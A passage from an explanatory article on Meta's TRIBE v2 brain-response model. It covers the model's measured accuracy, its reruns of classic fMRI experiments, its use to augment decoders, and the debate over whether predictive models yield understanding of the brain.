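A model can also raise its correlation by predicting changes that have nothing to do with the film, such as slow drift in the scanner signal. If drift made up a tenth of the variance at some place in the brain, a prediction that matched only the drift would score √0.1, or about 0.32, the same as TRIBE v1's score on *Friends*.

d'Ascoli and colleagues found that drift was especially pronounced in two of the four training datasets, the podcast stories and the silent clips. They removed it for TRIBE v2, but the contest data still contained it. That was equally true for every team, so the ranking stands, but part of the 0.2146 could reflect drift.

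Activity at neighboring points in the brain also tends to rise and fall together, so a model can score well at thousands of points by predicting the average of each region. *RABBiT* measured this effect in its own model after ten minutes of calibration on each new listener. The model's correlation was 0.18 for the average activity of a language region and 0.07 for the detail that remained after subtracting that average from every point. A similar test of TRIBE v2 would show how much its 20,484 cortical points add to a prediction for a few hundred regions.

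*NeuroWorld* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection, which is that TRIBE v2 has access to later parts of the stimulus. Its score therefore measures how well it reconstructs a response from the film before and after that moment, which is easier than forecasting. The NeuroWorld model receives the film only up to the current moment, but it also receives earlier measurements of the viewer's brain activity. TRIBE v2 never receives such measurements, so the two models' scores are not comparable.

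### Tests by other teams

In July 2026, a team at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems made the most direct challenge to TRIBE v2's accuracy. The team compared the released version of TRIBE v2 with its own much smaller model, RABBiT, on seven spoken stories and the English audiobook of *The Little Prince*. The brain recordings came from two of the datasets that Meta had used to test TRIBE v2, and included 324 listeners whose data had not been used to train RABBiT.

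RABBiT matched the group response better than TRIBE v2 did on average across the language regions. Its lead was largest in the auditory cortex and the temporal language areas. The two models did about equally well in the frontal language areas, and TRIBE v2 did better in the precuneus and the neighboring posterior cingulate cortex, which lie on the inner surface of the brain toward the back.

Timing errors can lower a correlation, so the researchers checked whether a mismatch between sound and scan explained the result. RABBiT led by 0.10 in one story and by 0.12 in one section of the audiobook, and it still led when they shifted the alignment by one scan in either direction.

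The conditions suited RABBiT, which takes only sound as input, while TRIBE v2 ran with its video input set to zero. RABBiT was also trained directly for high correlations, whereas TRIBE v2 was trained to minimize squared error. But the team used Meta's own code and weights and confirmed that TRIBE v2's whole-brain scores fell within the range Meta had reported. The result is good evidence that TRIBE v2 is not the most accurate model for speech, but it is not evidence about the model's accuracy for films.

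It also suggests what the frozen features cost. Without brain-tuning, RABBiT's performance dropped to about 60 percent of its usual level.

Other researchers have tested TRIBE v2 on charts, which are far from anything in its training films. In *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026) gave the model the images from an earlier experiment in which people looked at bubble charts and three-dimensional surface charts, in color and in gray. The model predicted the correct direction for 11 of the 14 differences in cortical activity that the experiment found, mostly in visual regions. Guessing would get at least 11 right about 3 percent of the time if the differences were independent, although differences in regions of one brain are unlikely to be. The result is encouraging for charts, but predicting the direction of a difference is a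 much weaker achievement than predicting its size.

*A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) combined TRIBE's predictions into one signal for the whole cortex and found that it did not predict which moments people replay, as recorded by YouTube. One possible reason is that the test used a whole-cortex signal, which discards differences between regions and leaves out the deeper structures involved in reward. Another is that the model was trained for accuracy on average, which may not preserve the contrast between one moment and the next.

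### Where the model is accurate

How accurately a model like TRIBE v2 predicts a brain region depends heavily on how similarly different people respond to the same film. Zhao and colleagues measured that similarity for each of 1,000 regions, then ranked the regions by it and by how well a linear model predicted them. The two rankings were almost identical on the Human Connectome Project data, with a correlation of 0.99. On the other two datasets it was 0.87 and 0.96. A low score on TRIBE v2's map may therefore reflect differences between viewers rather than a failure of the model, even in a region that responds strongly to the film.

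Some of the activity that models miss in the low-scoring regions can be predicted from the viewer's recent brain scans. The Maryland team gave a linear model the last eight scans as well as the film, and updated the scans every 32 seconds. Accuracy improved about twice as much in regions associated with cognitive control and inward-directed thought as in the visual regions. Part of this gain comes from the BOLD signal changing slowly, which makes it easy to extrapolate. But a model that receives only the film has no information about the viewer's current state, and without fine-tuning it must give the same prediction for everyone.

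"Accurate" here means that TRIBE v2 predicts when a group's shared response will rise and fall, and does so better than a linear model with the same features. Bladon and Bent point out that a high score may not show what a region responds to. Faces and voices usually appear together in films, so a model could track voices and still score well in a region that responds to faces. To find out which of the two drives the model's prediction, researchers have to present faces and voices separately.

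## Classic brain experiments rerun on the model

Neuroscientists find out what a brain region responds to with a functional localizer, a standard experiment that compares responses to two or more kinds of stimulus, such as pictures of faces and pictures of places. d'Ascoli and colleagues ran this kind of test on TRIBE v2 as an in-silico experiment, using stimuli from a real study and the model's predictions in place of brain scans.

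The experiments came from Individual Brain Charting, a project that scanned a small group of volunteers as they performed a long series of classic tasks. TRIBE v2 was not trained on these scans, so the researchers could test each simulated result against a real one.

### The face localizer, step by step

The researchers turned each of the project's photographs into a static one-second video. They fed these to the model in random order, one every eight seconds, and used the layer for unseen subjects, which predicts the response of an average person. The predicted activity in the visual areas rose after each picture and peaked five seconds later, as real activity does in people. The timing is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had built a five-second offset into the training.

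At every point on the cortex they then took the prediction for five seconds after the picture appeared, and subtracted the average prediction for the other categories:

face contrast at point *v* = *P*(*v*, faces) − average of *P*(*v*, *c*) over the other categories *c*

Suppose the model predicts a response of 0.30 to faces, 0.15 to bodies, and 0 to places and written characters at one point in the brain. The contrast for faces is 0.30 minus the average of the other three, 0.05, which gives 0.25. At a point where the model predicts 0.30 for every picture, the contrast is zero, although the response to faces is just as strong. The subtraction removes the response to whatever all the pictures have in common, such as light and edges, and leaves the preference for faces. Repeating it for bodies, places and written characters gives a map for each.

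For language, the researchers followed the original project and fitted a general linear model, the usual way to estimate how much each experimental condition contributes to the signal.

### What the model recovered

| Contrast | What the volunteers received | What the model received | Where the predicted difference appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, places, bodies or written characters against other pictures | flashed pictures | the same pictures as static videos | the known face, place, body and word areas |
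| Speech against the rest of a film | a film that the researchers could not download | segments of the films and television in the Algonauts data | auditory association cortex and, more weakly, Broca's area |
| Speech against natural sounds | recordings | recordings, eight seconds apart | the same areas |
| Emotional against physical pain | French sentences | English translations in a synthetic voice | the temporo-parietal junction and middle temporal gyrus |
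| Sentences against word lists | French text | English translations in a synthetic voice | the left hemisphere, including the temporo-parietal junction |
| Complex against simple sentences | French text | English translations in a synthetic voice | the left hemisphere, including Broca's area |

The picture results are the most convincing. TRIBE v2 had learned from films in which faces, bodies and rooms appear together, and none of its training volunteers had looked at still photographs. It still predicted separate brain areas for each category in roughly the right places.

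The language reruns followed the original experiments less closely. The volunteers read French, while the model received English translations in a synthetic voice. A sentence with complicated grammar in French may have simpler grammar in English. The model's maps still matched the volunteers' maps, which suggests that these contrasts don't depend much on the exact wording or language. But if the maps had disagreed, it would have been unclear whether the model or the translation caused the mismatch.

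Another problem is that the substitute for the missing film may overlap with the training data. The Algonauts data come from the four *Friends* viewers who supplied most of the training hours, and d'Ascoli and colleagues don't say whether they used only segments from held-out episodes. If they didn't, the comparison partly reuses data the model was trained on.

To measure agreement, the researchers divided the cortex into 360 parcels using an atlas, averaged the contrast within each parcel, and correlated the predicted values with the measured ones. For the picture experiments they report a significant correlation. The correlation mostly reflects the broad layout of the map. The fusiform face area is one parcel in each hemisphere, so a model could miss it completely and still score well by distinguishing visual cortex from the rest of the cortex. The researchers also marked the relevant parcels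 individually, and a high value for faces in the face parcels is better evidence than the overall correlation. Researchers can still choose different parcels to represent the same area. For the place area, d'Ascoli and colleagues used a parcel called PH, whereas Bladon and Bent used three others with the same atlas and model.

Neighboring parcels also tend to behave alike, so a good match by chance is more likely than a standard significance test assumes. To account for this, Strawa rotated each predicted map around the brain's surface many times and checked how often a rotated map fitted the anatomy as well as the original. The model's preference for moving dots was in the right place by that test. Of the 1 percent of points that preferred motion most strongly, 22 percent lay in the known motion area, which covers only 0.42 percent of the cortex.

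Strawa wrote down four expectations before running the model, and one result shows why that matters. In people, the center and the edge of the visual field activate different parts of the early visual cortex. Researchers map this arrangement with rings that grow outward from the center of the screen. With Strawa's standard rings, the predicted map did not correlate significantly with the human one (−0.13). With rings of other sizes or proportions, the correlation rose to between 0.44 and 0.76. Strawa attributes the change to overall properties of the images, because every other test for a map of position was negative. A researcher who started with one of the other sets of rings could have stopped there and reported that TRIBE v2 recovers a classic finding.

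Nasirzadeh Orang and While found a different limit when they gave the model images from an experiment on bubble charts and surface charts. The original volunteers had to answer a multiple-choice question about each chart. TRIBE v2 treats any text as speech, so it has no obvious way to receive a written question, and the researchers left the questions out. The differences the model predicted in frontal areas were among the smallest, which would make sense if the volunteers had used those areas to work out the answers. The missing questions less easily explain why the model predicted more activity for surface charts in the upper left parietal lobe, where the volunteers had shown more for bubble charts.

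### Testing theories without human subjects

Meta says in its announcement that TRIBE v2 lets researchers test theories without human subjects, but later says only that they don't need human subjects "in every experiment". The paper is more cautious still, calling TRIBE v2 a "digital model" rather than a "digital twin". It suggests using the model to screen experiments before running them in a scanner, and to get more out of existing data.

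The paper's evidence supports the cautious version. D'Ascoli and colleagues simulated only experiments whose results neuroscientists already knew, and they judged the model's predictions by comparing them with human scans. A researcher testing a new theory has no such scans for comparison.

"Twin" is also a strong word for a model of an average observer who has no task and no memory of having seen a film before. D'Ascoli and colleagues say that treating the brain as a passive observer is a more fundamental limitation than the coarseness of fMRI.

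Older work supports Meta's claim better. In 2021, N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues built encoding models of the face, place and body areas and used them to look for counterexamples to the theory that each area prefers a single category. They searched a huge collection of images for those with the highest predicted responses, and also generated new ones. All the top images clearly belonged to the expected category. No laboratory could show a volunteer that many pictures, so scanning alone could not have tested the theory this way. But the search could find only exceptions that the model predicted. If a real face area responds strongly to some odd object and the model doesn't predict it, the theory passes a test it should have failed.

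### How much scanning the predictions can replace

Decoders that identify which picture a person was looking at from a brain scan usually need many hours of scans from that person. A June 2026 study from Meta, *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation*, measured how much TRIBE v2 could reduce that requirement. The researchers trained decoders on a mixture of real scans and TRIBE v2's predicted responses to photographs that the person had never seen, then tested them only on real scans. The decoder ranked all the test pictures by how well they fit a scan, and succeeded if the one the person was looking at was among the top ten.

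The synthetic scans helped most when real ones were scarce. With a tenth of the real data, a linear decoder did best with eight synthetic scans for every real one. The largest improvement in the study was 68 percent over training on the same real scans alone. On the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which volunteers looked at thousands of photographs in a 7-tesla scanner, the linear decoder needed only about seven hours of real scans to match the accuracy it reached when trained on all ten. On a second dataset, BOLD5000, it needed about four hours instead of thirteen. A more complex decoder gained less and still needed about nine tenths of the real data on both datasets.

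To test whether the improvement came only from having more training examples, the researchers shuffled the synthetic scans so that each was paired with the wrong picture. The correct pairing did better on average for all eight volunteers, so TRIBE v2's predictions contain information about individual pictures. This is a more demanding test than the localizers, which only need the predictions to differ between categories.

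The best results still required real scans of the volunteer whose brain activity was being decoded. When trained only on synthetic scans, the linear decoder performed at chance on the Natural Scenes Dataset and only slightly better than chance on BOLD5000, while the complex decoder beat chance on both. Too many synthetic scans also made some decoders worse, and the best proportion varied with the dataset and the decoder, so researchers have to find it using real data. The study's explanation for why synthetic scans can help is that they add variety and information about the average response, which stabilizes a decoder trained on too little data from one person.

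### Predictions that researchers then checked in brains

Recovering a known result is the easiest test for a simulated experiment, because researchers know what to look for and can adjust the stimuli until they find it. A harder test is to predict a result that nobody has measured and then confirm it in people or animals. An even harder one is to predict what happens when researchers intervene in the brain itself, for example with an electric current.

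In 2019, experiments began to confirm new predictions from models of particular neurons and brain regions. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a deep network to design images for recording sites in area V4 of the monkey visual cortex. The images, many of which looked like nothing in nature, raised activity at those sites above the levels that natural pictures produced. Edgar Walker and colleagues fitted a network to the responses of neurons in the mouse primary visual cortex, computed the image that should excite each neuron most, and showed the images to the same mice. The images excited the neurons, and many were more complex than the striped patches that textbooks describe as ideal for this area.

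In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues extended the approach to human language. They fitted a model based on GPT to fMRI responses to 1,000 sentences, then used it to select new sentences that it predicted would strongly drive or suppress the language network. The sentences had the predicted effects in people whose data had not been used to fit the model. The researchers still had to work out for themselves what the effective sentences had in common, and they found that how surprising and how well formed a sentence was strongly affected the response.

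Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues (2025), in *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex*, applied the method to pairs of regions. They fitted encoding models to data from eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset and predicted each person's response to all 73,000 of its photographs, about seven times as many as anyone had seen in the scanner. They then searched for pictures that would drive one region and suppress another. The pictures predicted to drive V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and suppress V4, a later one, tended to show fine texture such as dense leaves. Those predicted to do the reverse tended to show objects on plain backgrounds, such as an airplane in the sky.

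The team showed these pictures to six new volunteers. The average activity of V1 and V4 changed as predicted in every condition but one. Pictures chosen to suppress V1 and drive V4 did suppress V1, but V4's activity did not rise significantly above its usual level. Neuroscientists already had evidence that V1 favors fine detail and V4 favors shapes, so the direction of these effects was largely expected. The new result was that a model could find photographs that affect the two regions differently in new people. The team tested only this pair of regions in new volunteers, so its findings about the others remain predictions.

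Gifford and colleagues also found pictures that made the detailed patterns of activity in V1 and V4 resemble each other. Many had a uniform sky in the upper half, which reduces activity in the parts of both regions that respond to the upper visual field. They could not have reached this explanation using TRIBE v2, because its predictions contain no usable map of the visual field.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) makes a bolder prediction, that the brain has networks selective for animals and for natural landscapes. It uses a model that was not trained on brain data. The researchers took a public AI model for video, sound and text, arranged its units on a flat sheet, and trained it further so that neighboring units would respond similarly. Patches that responded most strongly to faces, scenes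 or speech formed on the sheet. So did partial maps of visual position and of pitch, which TRIBE v2 lacks despite being trained on 452 hours of brain scans. The researchers then grouped video clips by the responses they produced in the model. One group contained faces, as expected. Two others contained animals and natural landscapes, for which the researchers had not found selective networks described in the literature.

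In an existing set of human scans, the animal and landscape clips produced stronger responses than other clips, mainly in the right prefrontal cortex. The model had predicted that such networks exist, but not where. Its sheet has no hemispheres and does not reproduce the positions of human brain regions, so the location came from the scans. Finding a region anywhere in the brain that responds more to animals is easier than confirming a prediction about a specific region. The result also rests on one dataset, and the researchers say it needs to be tested with new stimuli and new volunteers.

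TRIBE v2 has not yet passed a comparable test. Bladon and Bent came closest to setting one up. They adjusted an image step by step to raise the model's predicted response in a chosen region relative to the rest of the cortex. The image for the face area developed eye-like, nose-like and mouth-like shapes, and its predicted response was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a photograph of a real face. Either the image is a super-stimulus, like those that Bashivan and colleagues found for monkeys, or it exploits a quirk of the network that has no counterpart in people. Showing it to volunteers in a scanner would show which, but Bladon and Bent left that for future work.

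*A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* reports that neither the whole-cortex signal nor the signal from cortical regions involved in judging value predicted replays. A program that learned from the whole predicted cortex reached a correlation of 0.47, but so did one that ignored the brain predictions and used the average replay curve of other videos. Nobody had scanned people watching the study's 48 videos, so it isn't clear whether TRIBE's predictions were wrong or whether real cortical activity would have done no better.

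### Predicting the effect of an intervention

In all these experiments, the stimulus reached the brain through the eyes or ears. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), researchers instead sent small currents through electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex of two monkeys, a late stage of visual processing that helps the animals recognize objects. They had matched the electrodes to positions in a network whose units are arranged on a sheet, like those of AlKhamissi and colleagues. By disturbing the network at one position, they could predict how a current at the matching electrode would change the monkey's choices. They used these predictions to select the sites and images.

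In a first experiment, the model's behavior correlated with the monkeys', and in a second, stimulation shifted the monkeys' choices. The electrodes' signal deteriorated before the team could test whether a better model would produce larger effects. The study used two animals, so its results are a proof of principle, but good predictions of ordinary visual responses cannot provide that proof by themselves.

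AlKhamissi and colleagues made similar interventions in their own model. When they suppressed the 10% of its visual units that were most selective for faces, the model almost stopped identifying faces but still recognized bodies, scenes and objects. When they artificially activated face units, it reported faces in nearly everything. This too reproduces a known result, since earlier studies that disrupted or stimulated face areas in people and monkeys found comparable effects. The researchers have not yet tested in people whether the newly found animal and landscape networks matter for perception.

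d'Ascoli and colleagues write that TRIBE v2 "provides a platform for interpreting neural function through intervention". Researchers can certainly intervene on its films and sounds. They cannot use it to predict what a current or an injury would do, because nothing in the model represents one brain region acting on another. It calculates each point of the predicted scan separately from the same shared list of numbers. If a researcher deleted the face area from the output, the predictions for every other part of the brain would stay exactly the same.

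## What counts as understanding a brain

The title of Meta's announcement described TRIBE v2 as "Trained to Understand How the Human Brain Processes Complex Stimuli", but the training only reduced the squared difference between predicted and measured scans. Stanford plans ten rounds of experiments for its own model. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute expects the work to deepen fundamental understanding of the brain and guide treatment for individual patients. In an interview for IBM Think's *The brain in the machine*, Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said that confusing prediction with understanding is a central misconception about AI systems.

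People in this debate judge understanding by at least four standards, and a model can meet one while failing the others. So two neuroscientists could agree on everything TRIBE v2 does and still disagree about whether it helps anyone understand the brain.

### Prediction, compression, mechanism, intelligibility

By the least demanding standard, scientists understand a brain region if they can reliably predict and control its responses. Brain-Score, a public leaderboard, ranks models on prediction alone. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter, describes a stronger version used in machine learning and statistics, which treats a causal explanation as a prediction that still holds after someone intervenes in the system. The essay argues for a stricter standard, because researchers have to measure and manipulate the system's parts to learn which predictions survive which interventions.

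A model that predicts neural activity well can't necessarily be used to control it. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models seemed to predict neural activity equally well. Researchers then used each model to design images meant to make neurons fire at precise levels, and recordings from monkeys that viewed the images showed differences between the models that weren't visible in the prediction scores.

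Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, wants explanations of the brain to be compressed. In his April 2026 essay in The Transmitter, *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, he defined a theory as a short description that accounts for a much larger body of observations. A person can hold a short theory in their head and run it like a small simulation, which Zador thinks produces the feeling of understanding. One of his examples is the ring attractor theory of head-direction cells, which fire when an animal faces a particular way. The theory models these cells as a ring with a single bump of activity that moves around it as the animal turns. One equation describes the ring and also explains how an animal can keep track of its position from its own movements.

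A false theory can give people a feeling of understanding, so that feeling would be a weak standard on its own. Zador's better argument is that compressed ideas carry over to new problems. Psychologists devised drift-diffusion models, in which evidence for a choice builds up until it reaches a threshold, to explain how people make decisions. The same models later explained why the activity of some neurons in the parietal cortex climbs steadily before a decision. Zador argues that a network that has only learned which outputs go with which inputs would not carry over to a new problem in this way.

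Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick, both at Brown University, hold that understanding requires an account of the mechanism. A mechanism is the parts of a system, what they do and how they are organized, which together produce what the system does. Serre and Pavlick ask whether a model has captured the specific process that generates brain activity or only one of many processes that would fit the data. They imagine a simulator whose output is indistinguishable from recordings of a real person, and argue that even this would pass only a test of prediction. If scientists didn't know how the simulator worked, they would have replaced one black box with another of similar complexity.

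A model might also share some of the brain's mechanisms and lack others. Pavlick told Rajpal (2026), in *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience*, that it was "extremely unlikely" that AI does exactly what humans do, and "pretty unlikely" that the two have nothing in common. Researchers also disagree about when a model counts as mechanistic. Samuel Nastase and colleagues have suggested that language models might provide a "fully mechanistic model" of language. Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, replies that a match between a model's representations and the brain's can narrow down the possible mechanisms but cannot by itself identify one.

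In *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, the philosopher of science Mazviita Chirimuuta (2020) uses intelligibility as a criterion for understanding. The criterion comes from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. De Regt and Dennis Dieks contrast such a theory with an oracle that gives correct predictions but no hint of how it arrived at them. A simple model of a visual neuron that adds up the light falling on one patch of the retina is intelligible, because anyone can see that more light there will mean a stronger response.

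Unlike compression, intelligibility depends on the training of the people who use a theory. Einstein's equation for gravity fits on one line, but few people can see what follows from it without a long calculation.

All these standards leave some role for accurate prediction, but Guest and van Rooij (2026) argue in *On Models, Prediction, and Scientific Roles Thereof* that models of cognition should not have to supply numerical predictions at all. They say such a model connects a theory with data and should not be confused with a statistical model fitted to the data. If they are right, a higher encoding score would be the wrong kind of evidence for choosing between theories of the mind.

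### A nerve fiber, a protein and a map

Zador contrasts two scientific successes. One is the set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical pulse that nerve cells use to signal. The other is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Jorge Luis Borges imagined an extreme case in his one-paragraph story "On Exactitude in Science" (1946), in which an empire's mapmakers draw a map as large as the empire. Later generations find the map useless and abandon it.

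| | Prediction and control | Compression | Mechanism | Intelligibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodgkin-Huxley equations | both | four variables | the currents, but not the channels that carry them | yes |
| AlphaFold | strong prediction of shapes | no | not of how a protein folds | no |
| Borges's map | perfect for whatever is there, no help with what a change would do | none | every part, but no activity | no |
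| TRIBE v2 | predicts average responses to films and speech, but not the effects of a current or injury | no | no | only in places |

Hodgkin and Huxley worked with a thick nerve fiber from a squid. Their main equation adds up the currents that change the voltage *V* across the fiber's membrane:

*C* × d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*(Na) × *m*³*h* × (*V* − *E*(Na)) − *g*(K) × *n*⁴ × (*V* − *E*(K)) − *g*(L) × (*V* − *E*(L))

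*C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and *I* is any current the experimenter adds. The other three terms are the currents carried by sodium (Na), potassium (K) and a small leak (L). Each *g* is a maximum conductance, and each *E* is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables *m*, *h* and *n* lie between 0 and 1 and describe how freely sodium and potassium can pass. When the voltage rises, *m* grows quickly and sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further. The other two variables respond more slowly. As *h* falls, the sodium current shuts off, while *n* grows and lets potassium out, and the voltage drops again.

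To find the numbers in these equations, Hodgkin and Huxley held the voltage at fixed levels and measured the currents. They then calculated what would happen in a fiber whose voltage was free to change. The calculated pulse traveled at 18.8 meters per second, compared with 21.2 in a real fiber. Predicting the pulse was a harder test than predicting more currents at fixed voltages.

The history of Hodgkin and Huxley's equations slightly complicates Zador's claim that nobody could have made the prediction without the understanding. Huxley needed weeks with a hand-cranked calculator to solve them, so even four variables were too many for anyone to calculate exactly in their head. A physiologist can still picture sodium flowing in and potassium flowing out, which is enough to foresee that blocking the potassium current will make the pulse last longer. Hodgkin and Huxley also warned that the equations'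 success was not evidence for the picture of the membrane they had in mind when they wrote them. For years, physiologists had an accurate, short and intelligible theory with part of the mechanism missing, before other researchers identified the protein channels that let the sodium and potassium through.

AlphaFold doesn't explain protein folding, but it supplies material for mechanistic explanations of what proteins do. Zador writes that it offers no explanatory model that a human can reason from, and that it "replaces the step where understanding would have happened". That is a fair description of folding, because AlphaFold gives a protein's final shape and not the path by which the chain of amino acids reaches it. But the shape also shows the protein's parts and how they are arranged, which biologists use to work out how the protein does its job, for example where a drug could attach.

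TRIBE v2 has no comparable by-product. It predicts a map of changes in blood oxygen, which can help a researcher decide where to look but doesn't describe the neurons there or how they are connected. People often defend brain models by comparing them with AlphaFold. The comparison is a good guide to how much laboratory work a model might save, but a poor guide to the explanations it might lead to.

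Borges's life-size map of an empire is accurate, but it fails because reading it takes as much effort as walking across the empire. An exact digital copy of a brain would have some of the same trouble, but unlike a map, it would let researchers silence any cell, restore it and repeat the experiment a thousand times. TRIBE v2 is far from such a copy, since it predicts activity at only 29,286 locations in a brain of about 86 billion neurons, yet it is still too large for anyone to read.

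### Does accuracy cost intelligibility?

For a long time, neuroscientists could have both prediction and understanding. Chirimuuta observes that many successful models of visual and motor neurons were simple, almost linear functions, which predicted well as long as the experiments were simple too. Recordings during natural vision and movement then gave scientists good reason to think that the neurons' real computations are complex and nonlinear. Artificial networks predict much better because they can approximate almost any such function. But the function a network has learned is spread over its connection weights, not written out as an equation. Chirimuuta concludes that neuroscientists now have to give up some understanding to predict better.

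Chirimuuta limits this claim to encoding models and decoders, which are meant to capture what neurons compute. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations don't refute it, because they describe how a membrane works. The claim applies to TRIBE v2, which is an encoding model.

In TRIBE v2, the trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility lies mainly in the choice of features. Replacing the transformer with the linear baseline loses some accuracy but adds little understanding, because the baseline uses the same features, and a weighted sum of 1,152 numbers is hardly intelligible if nobody can say what the numbers stand for. To regain the kind of intelligibility that Chirimuuta describes, researchers would have to return to features such as loudness, movement and the presence of a face.

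Some of TRIBE v2's behavior can still be understood. Anyone who knows that the model averages its video features over the whole picture can guess, without running it, that it will have trouble distinguishing left from right. Strawa's checkerboard test confirmed this. Chirimuuta argues that networks in general are not literally black boxes, since their builders know so much about how they are built. Here, though, that knowledge explains a failure of the model but nothing about the visual cortex.

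The trade-off need not be permanent, because intelligibility depends on what scientists know and can do. Better methods for analyzing networks might make them easier to reason about. But the brain's own computations may have no short description. In that case, neuroscientists would be wrong to expect one and would do better to follow The Transmitter's *Accepting the bitter lesson and embracing the brain's complexity*.

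Chirimuuta also concludes that if simple models give understanding despite being less accurate, then understanding cannot consist of knowing true explanations. Chirimuuta prefers to see it as a skill, or as a benefit that scientists often get from idealizations they know to be false, such as the neuron that merely adds up light. Serre and Pavlick would probably disagree, because their standard example of failure is a theory that predicts well but misdescribes the mechanism, like Ptolemy's epicycles.

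### "By construction"

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, told IBM Think that large generative AI models are beautiful engineering and may or may not be useful. "By construction," he said, "they cannot advance our understanding of the brain." His reason was that understanding something means explaining it.

Friston's published remark is short, but his argument is probably that a model engineered to reproduce data doesn't explain how the brain produces the data, because reproducing them doesn't require the model's parts to correspond to parts of the brain. Friston helped to develop dynamic causal modelling, an fMRI method in which researchers first propose which brain regions influence which others, and then estimate the strength of each influence from the scans. TRIBE v2 contains no such influences, so Friston is right that the model is not itself an explanation.

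To say that such models "cannot advance our understanding" is a much stronger claim. Biologists learned about cells by using microscopes, even though nobody builds a microscope to explain the cell. Takuya Ito of IBM Research made this comparison in the same set of interviews, describing large AI models as tools like a new imaging technology. Stanislaw Wozniak, also at IBM, said that they help researchers find patterns in datasets too large to search by hand. Toneva accepts that nobody built the models to explain the brain and proposes treating them like laboratory animals, which scientists alter to see what changes.

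Jean-Rémi King, who co-wrote the TRIBE v2 paper, is more hopeful and calls AI "a paradigm shift". He argues that controlled experiments give precise answers about one variable at a time, but that after decades of them the answers don't fit together. A single model trained on many people, senses and tasks could show how the results relate. It would compress many models into one, though no one could hold all of it in mind. Reruns of known experiments on TRIBE v2 offer some support, because the same model reproduced findings about faces, places, speech and grammar that came from separate lines of research. But the model recovered the locations of the responses, which are only part of what a unified account would have to explain.

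One case in which a predictive model led to an explanation would refute the claim that such models "cannot" provide one. Gifford and colleagues' search for photographs that affect two visual areas differently comes close, because the researchers could see what the selected pictures had in common. Their models were smaller than the ones Friston was discussing, but were also built purely to predict. The researchers used the models to narrow the search and then came up with the idea themselves, much as Ito's comparison would suggest.

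### Brunton and Mineault on explanation

The Society for Neuroscience asks whether high encoding scores "constitute understanding". The two sides of the exchange in *The Journal of Neuroscience* differ mainly over what should be added to prediction, and neither needs to claim that a high score is an explanation.

Brunton starts from the premise that brains evolved to control bodies. To conclude from this that leaving out the body limits what anyone can learn, one must also assume that explaining a computation includes saying what it is for, and that its purpose lies in what the animal does. On those assumptions, a model of someone who lies still and watches films leaves out part of the explanation, however accurate its predictions are.

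Few biologists would dispute the premise about evolution, but the added step is more open to question. Hodgkin and Huxley cut their nerve fiber out of the squid and could still explain how it carries a pulse, so some computations and mechanisms can be understood in isolation. But their equations don't explain why a squid has such a thick fiber. Thick fibers conduct faster, and this one triggers the muscles that squirt out water when the animal escapes, so explaining its thickness requires considering the body. Brunton's conclusion therefore holds for questions about purpose but is weaker for questions about how a piece of tissue works.

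Mineault's argument begins with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Minyoung Huh and colleagues in 2024, that networks trained on large and varied data tend to end up representing the world in the same way, whatever their design. If brains represented it in exactly the same way too, neuroscientists could stop working on representation and wait for AI to improve. Shahab Bakhtiari, one of Mineault's collaborators, describes a "research depression" among colleagues who fear this. But Mineault holds that brains and networks agree only in part. Any two capable systems should be similar, so only the differences need special explanation, and they can reveal constraints peculiar to the brain. In the journal article, Mineault concludes that divergence "becomes a central object of study".

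On this view, a predictive model accounts for whatever any well-trained network would share with a brain, and neuroscientists should try to explain the rest. Mineault illustrates the idea with an experiment by Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar (2026). Researchers normally predict neurons from the units of a network, but Muzellec and Kar also predicted the network's units from the neurons, which was harder. The network seems to represent features that the brain doesn't. Networks trained to resist adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to fool them, were easier to predict from the neurons. Mineault favors the interpretation that ordinary networks pick up many fragile features, while brains keep fewer and sturdier ones.

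This is a real hypothesis about the brain, drawn from comparing predictions, but it does not yet describe a mechanism. Several quite different circuits could keep only sturdy features, and choosing between them would require examining or disturbing the neurons. An electrode array also records only some of the neurons, so a feature that seems absent from the brain could be present in unrecorded ones.

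The argument is also difficult to apply to whole-brain models such as TRIBE v2, because a low score may only reflect differences between viewers, as Zhao and colleagues' results suggest, rather than a difference in how brains and AI networks represent the film. Mineault's program needs recordings good enough to distinguish these two causes, which is one reason shared data are so important to it.

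### If useful predictions were enough

Zador concedes that society funds science mainly for its practical benefits, not for the beauty of understanding. The US National Endowment for the Arts has a budget of around $200 million a year, while the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation together receive more than $50 billion, about 250 times as much. If AI produced drugs that reach the brain and stimulation patterns that stop seizures, the public would probably not mind that nobody understood them. Zador still wants explanations, for practical as well as aesthetic reasons. A network trained on simulated planetary orbits predicted them very well without learning the law of gravity, and Zador argues that nobody could send a rocket to the moon with such a model.

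Doctors have often used treatments without knowing how they work. Surgeons began using ether in the 1840s, and scientists still dispute how general anesthetics cause unconsciousness. Serre and Pavlick want science to find mechanisms, but they also name several areas where better predictions could help patients directly: brain stimulation that adapts to the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, detection of early signs of depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and implants that restore walking after a spinal cord injury.

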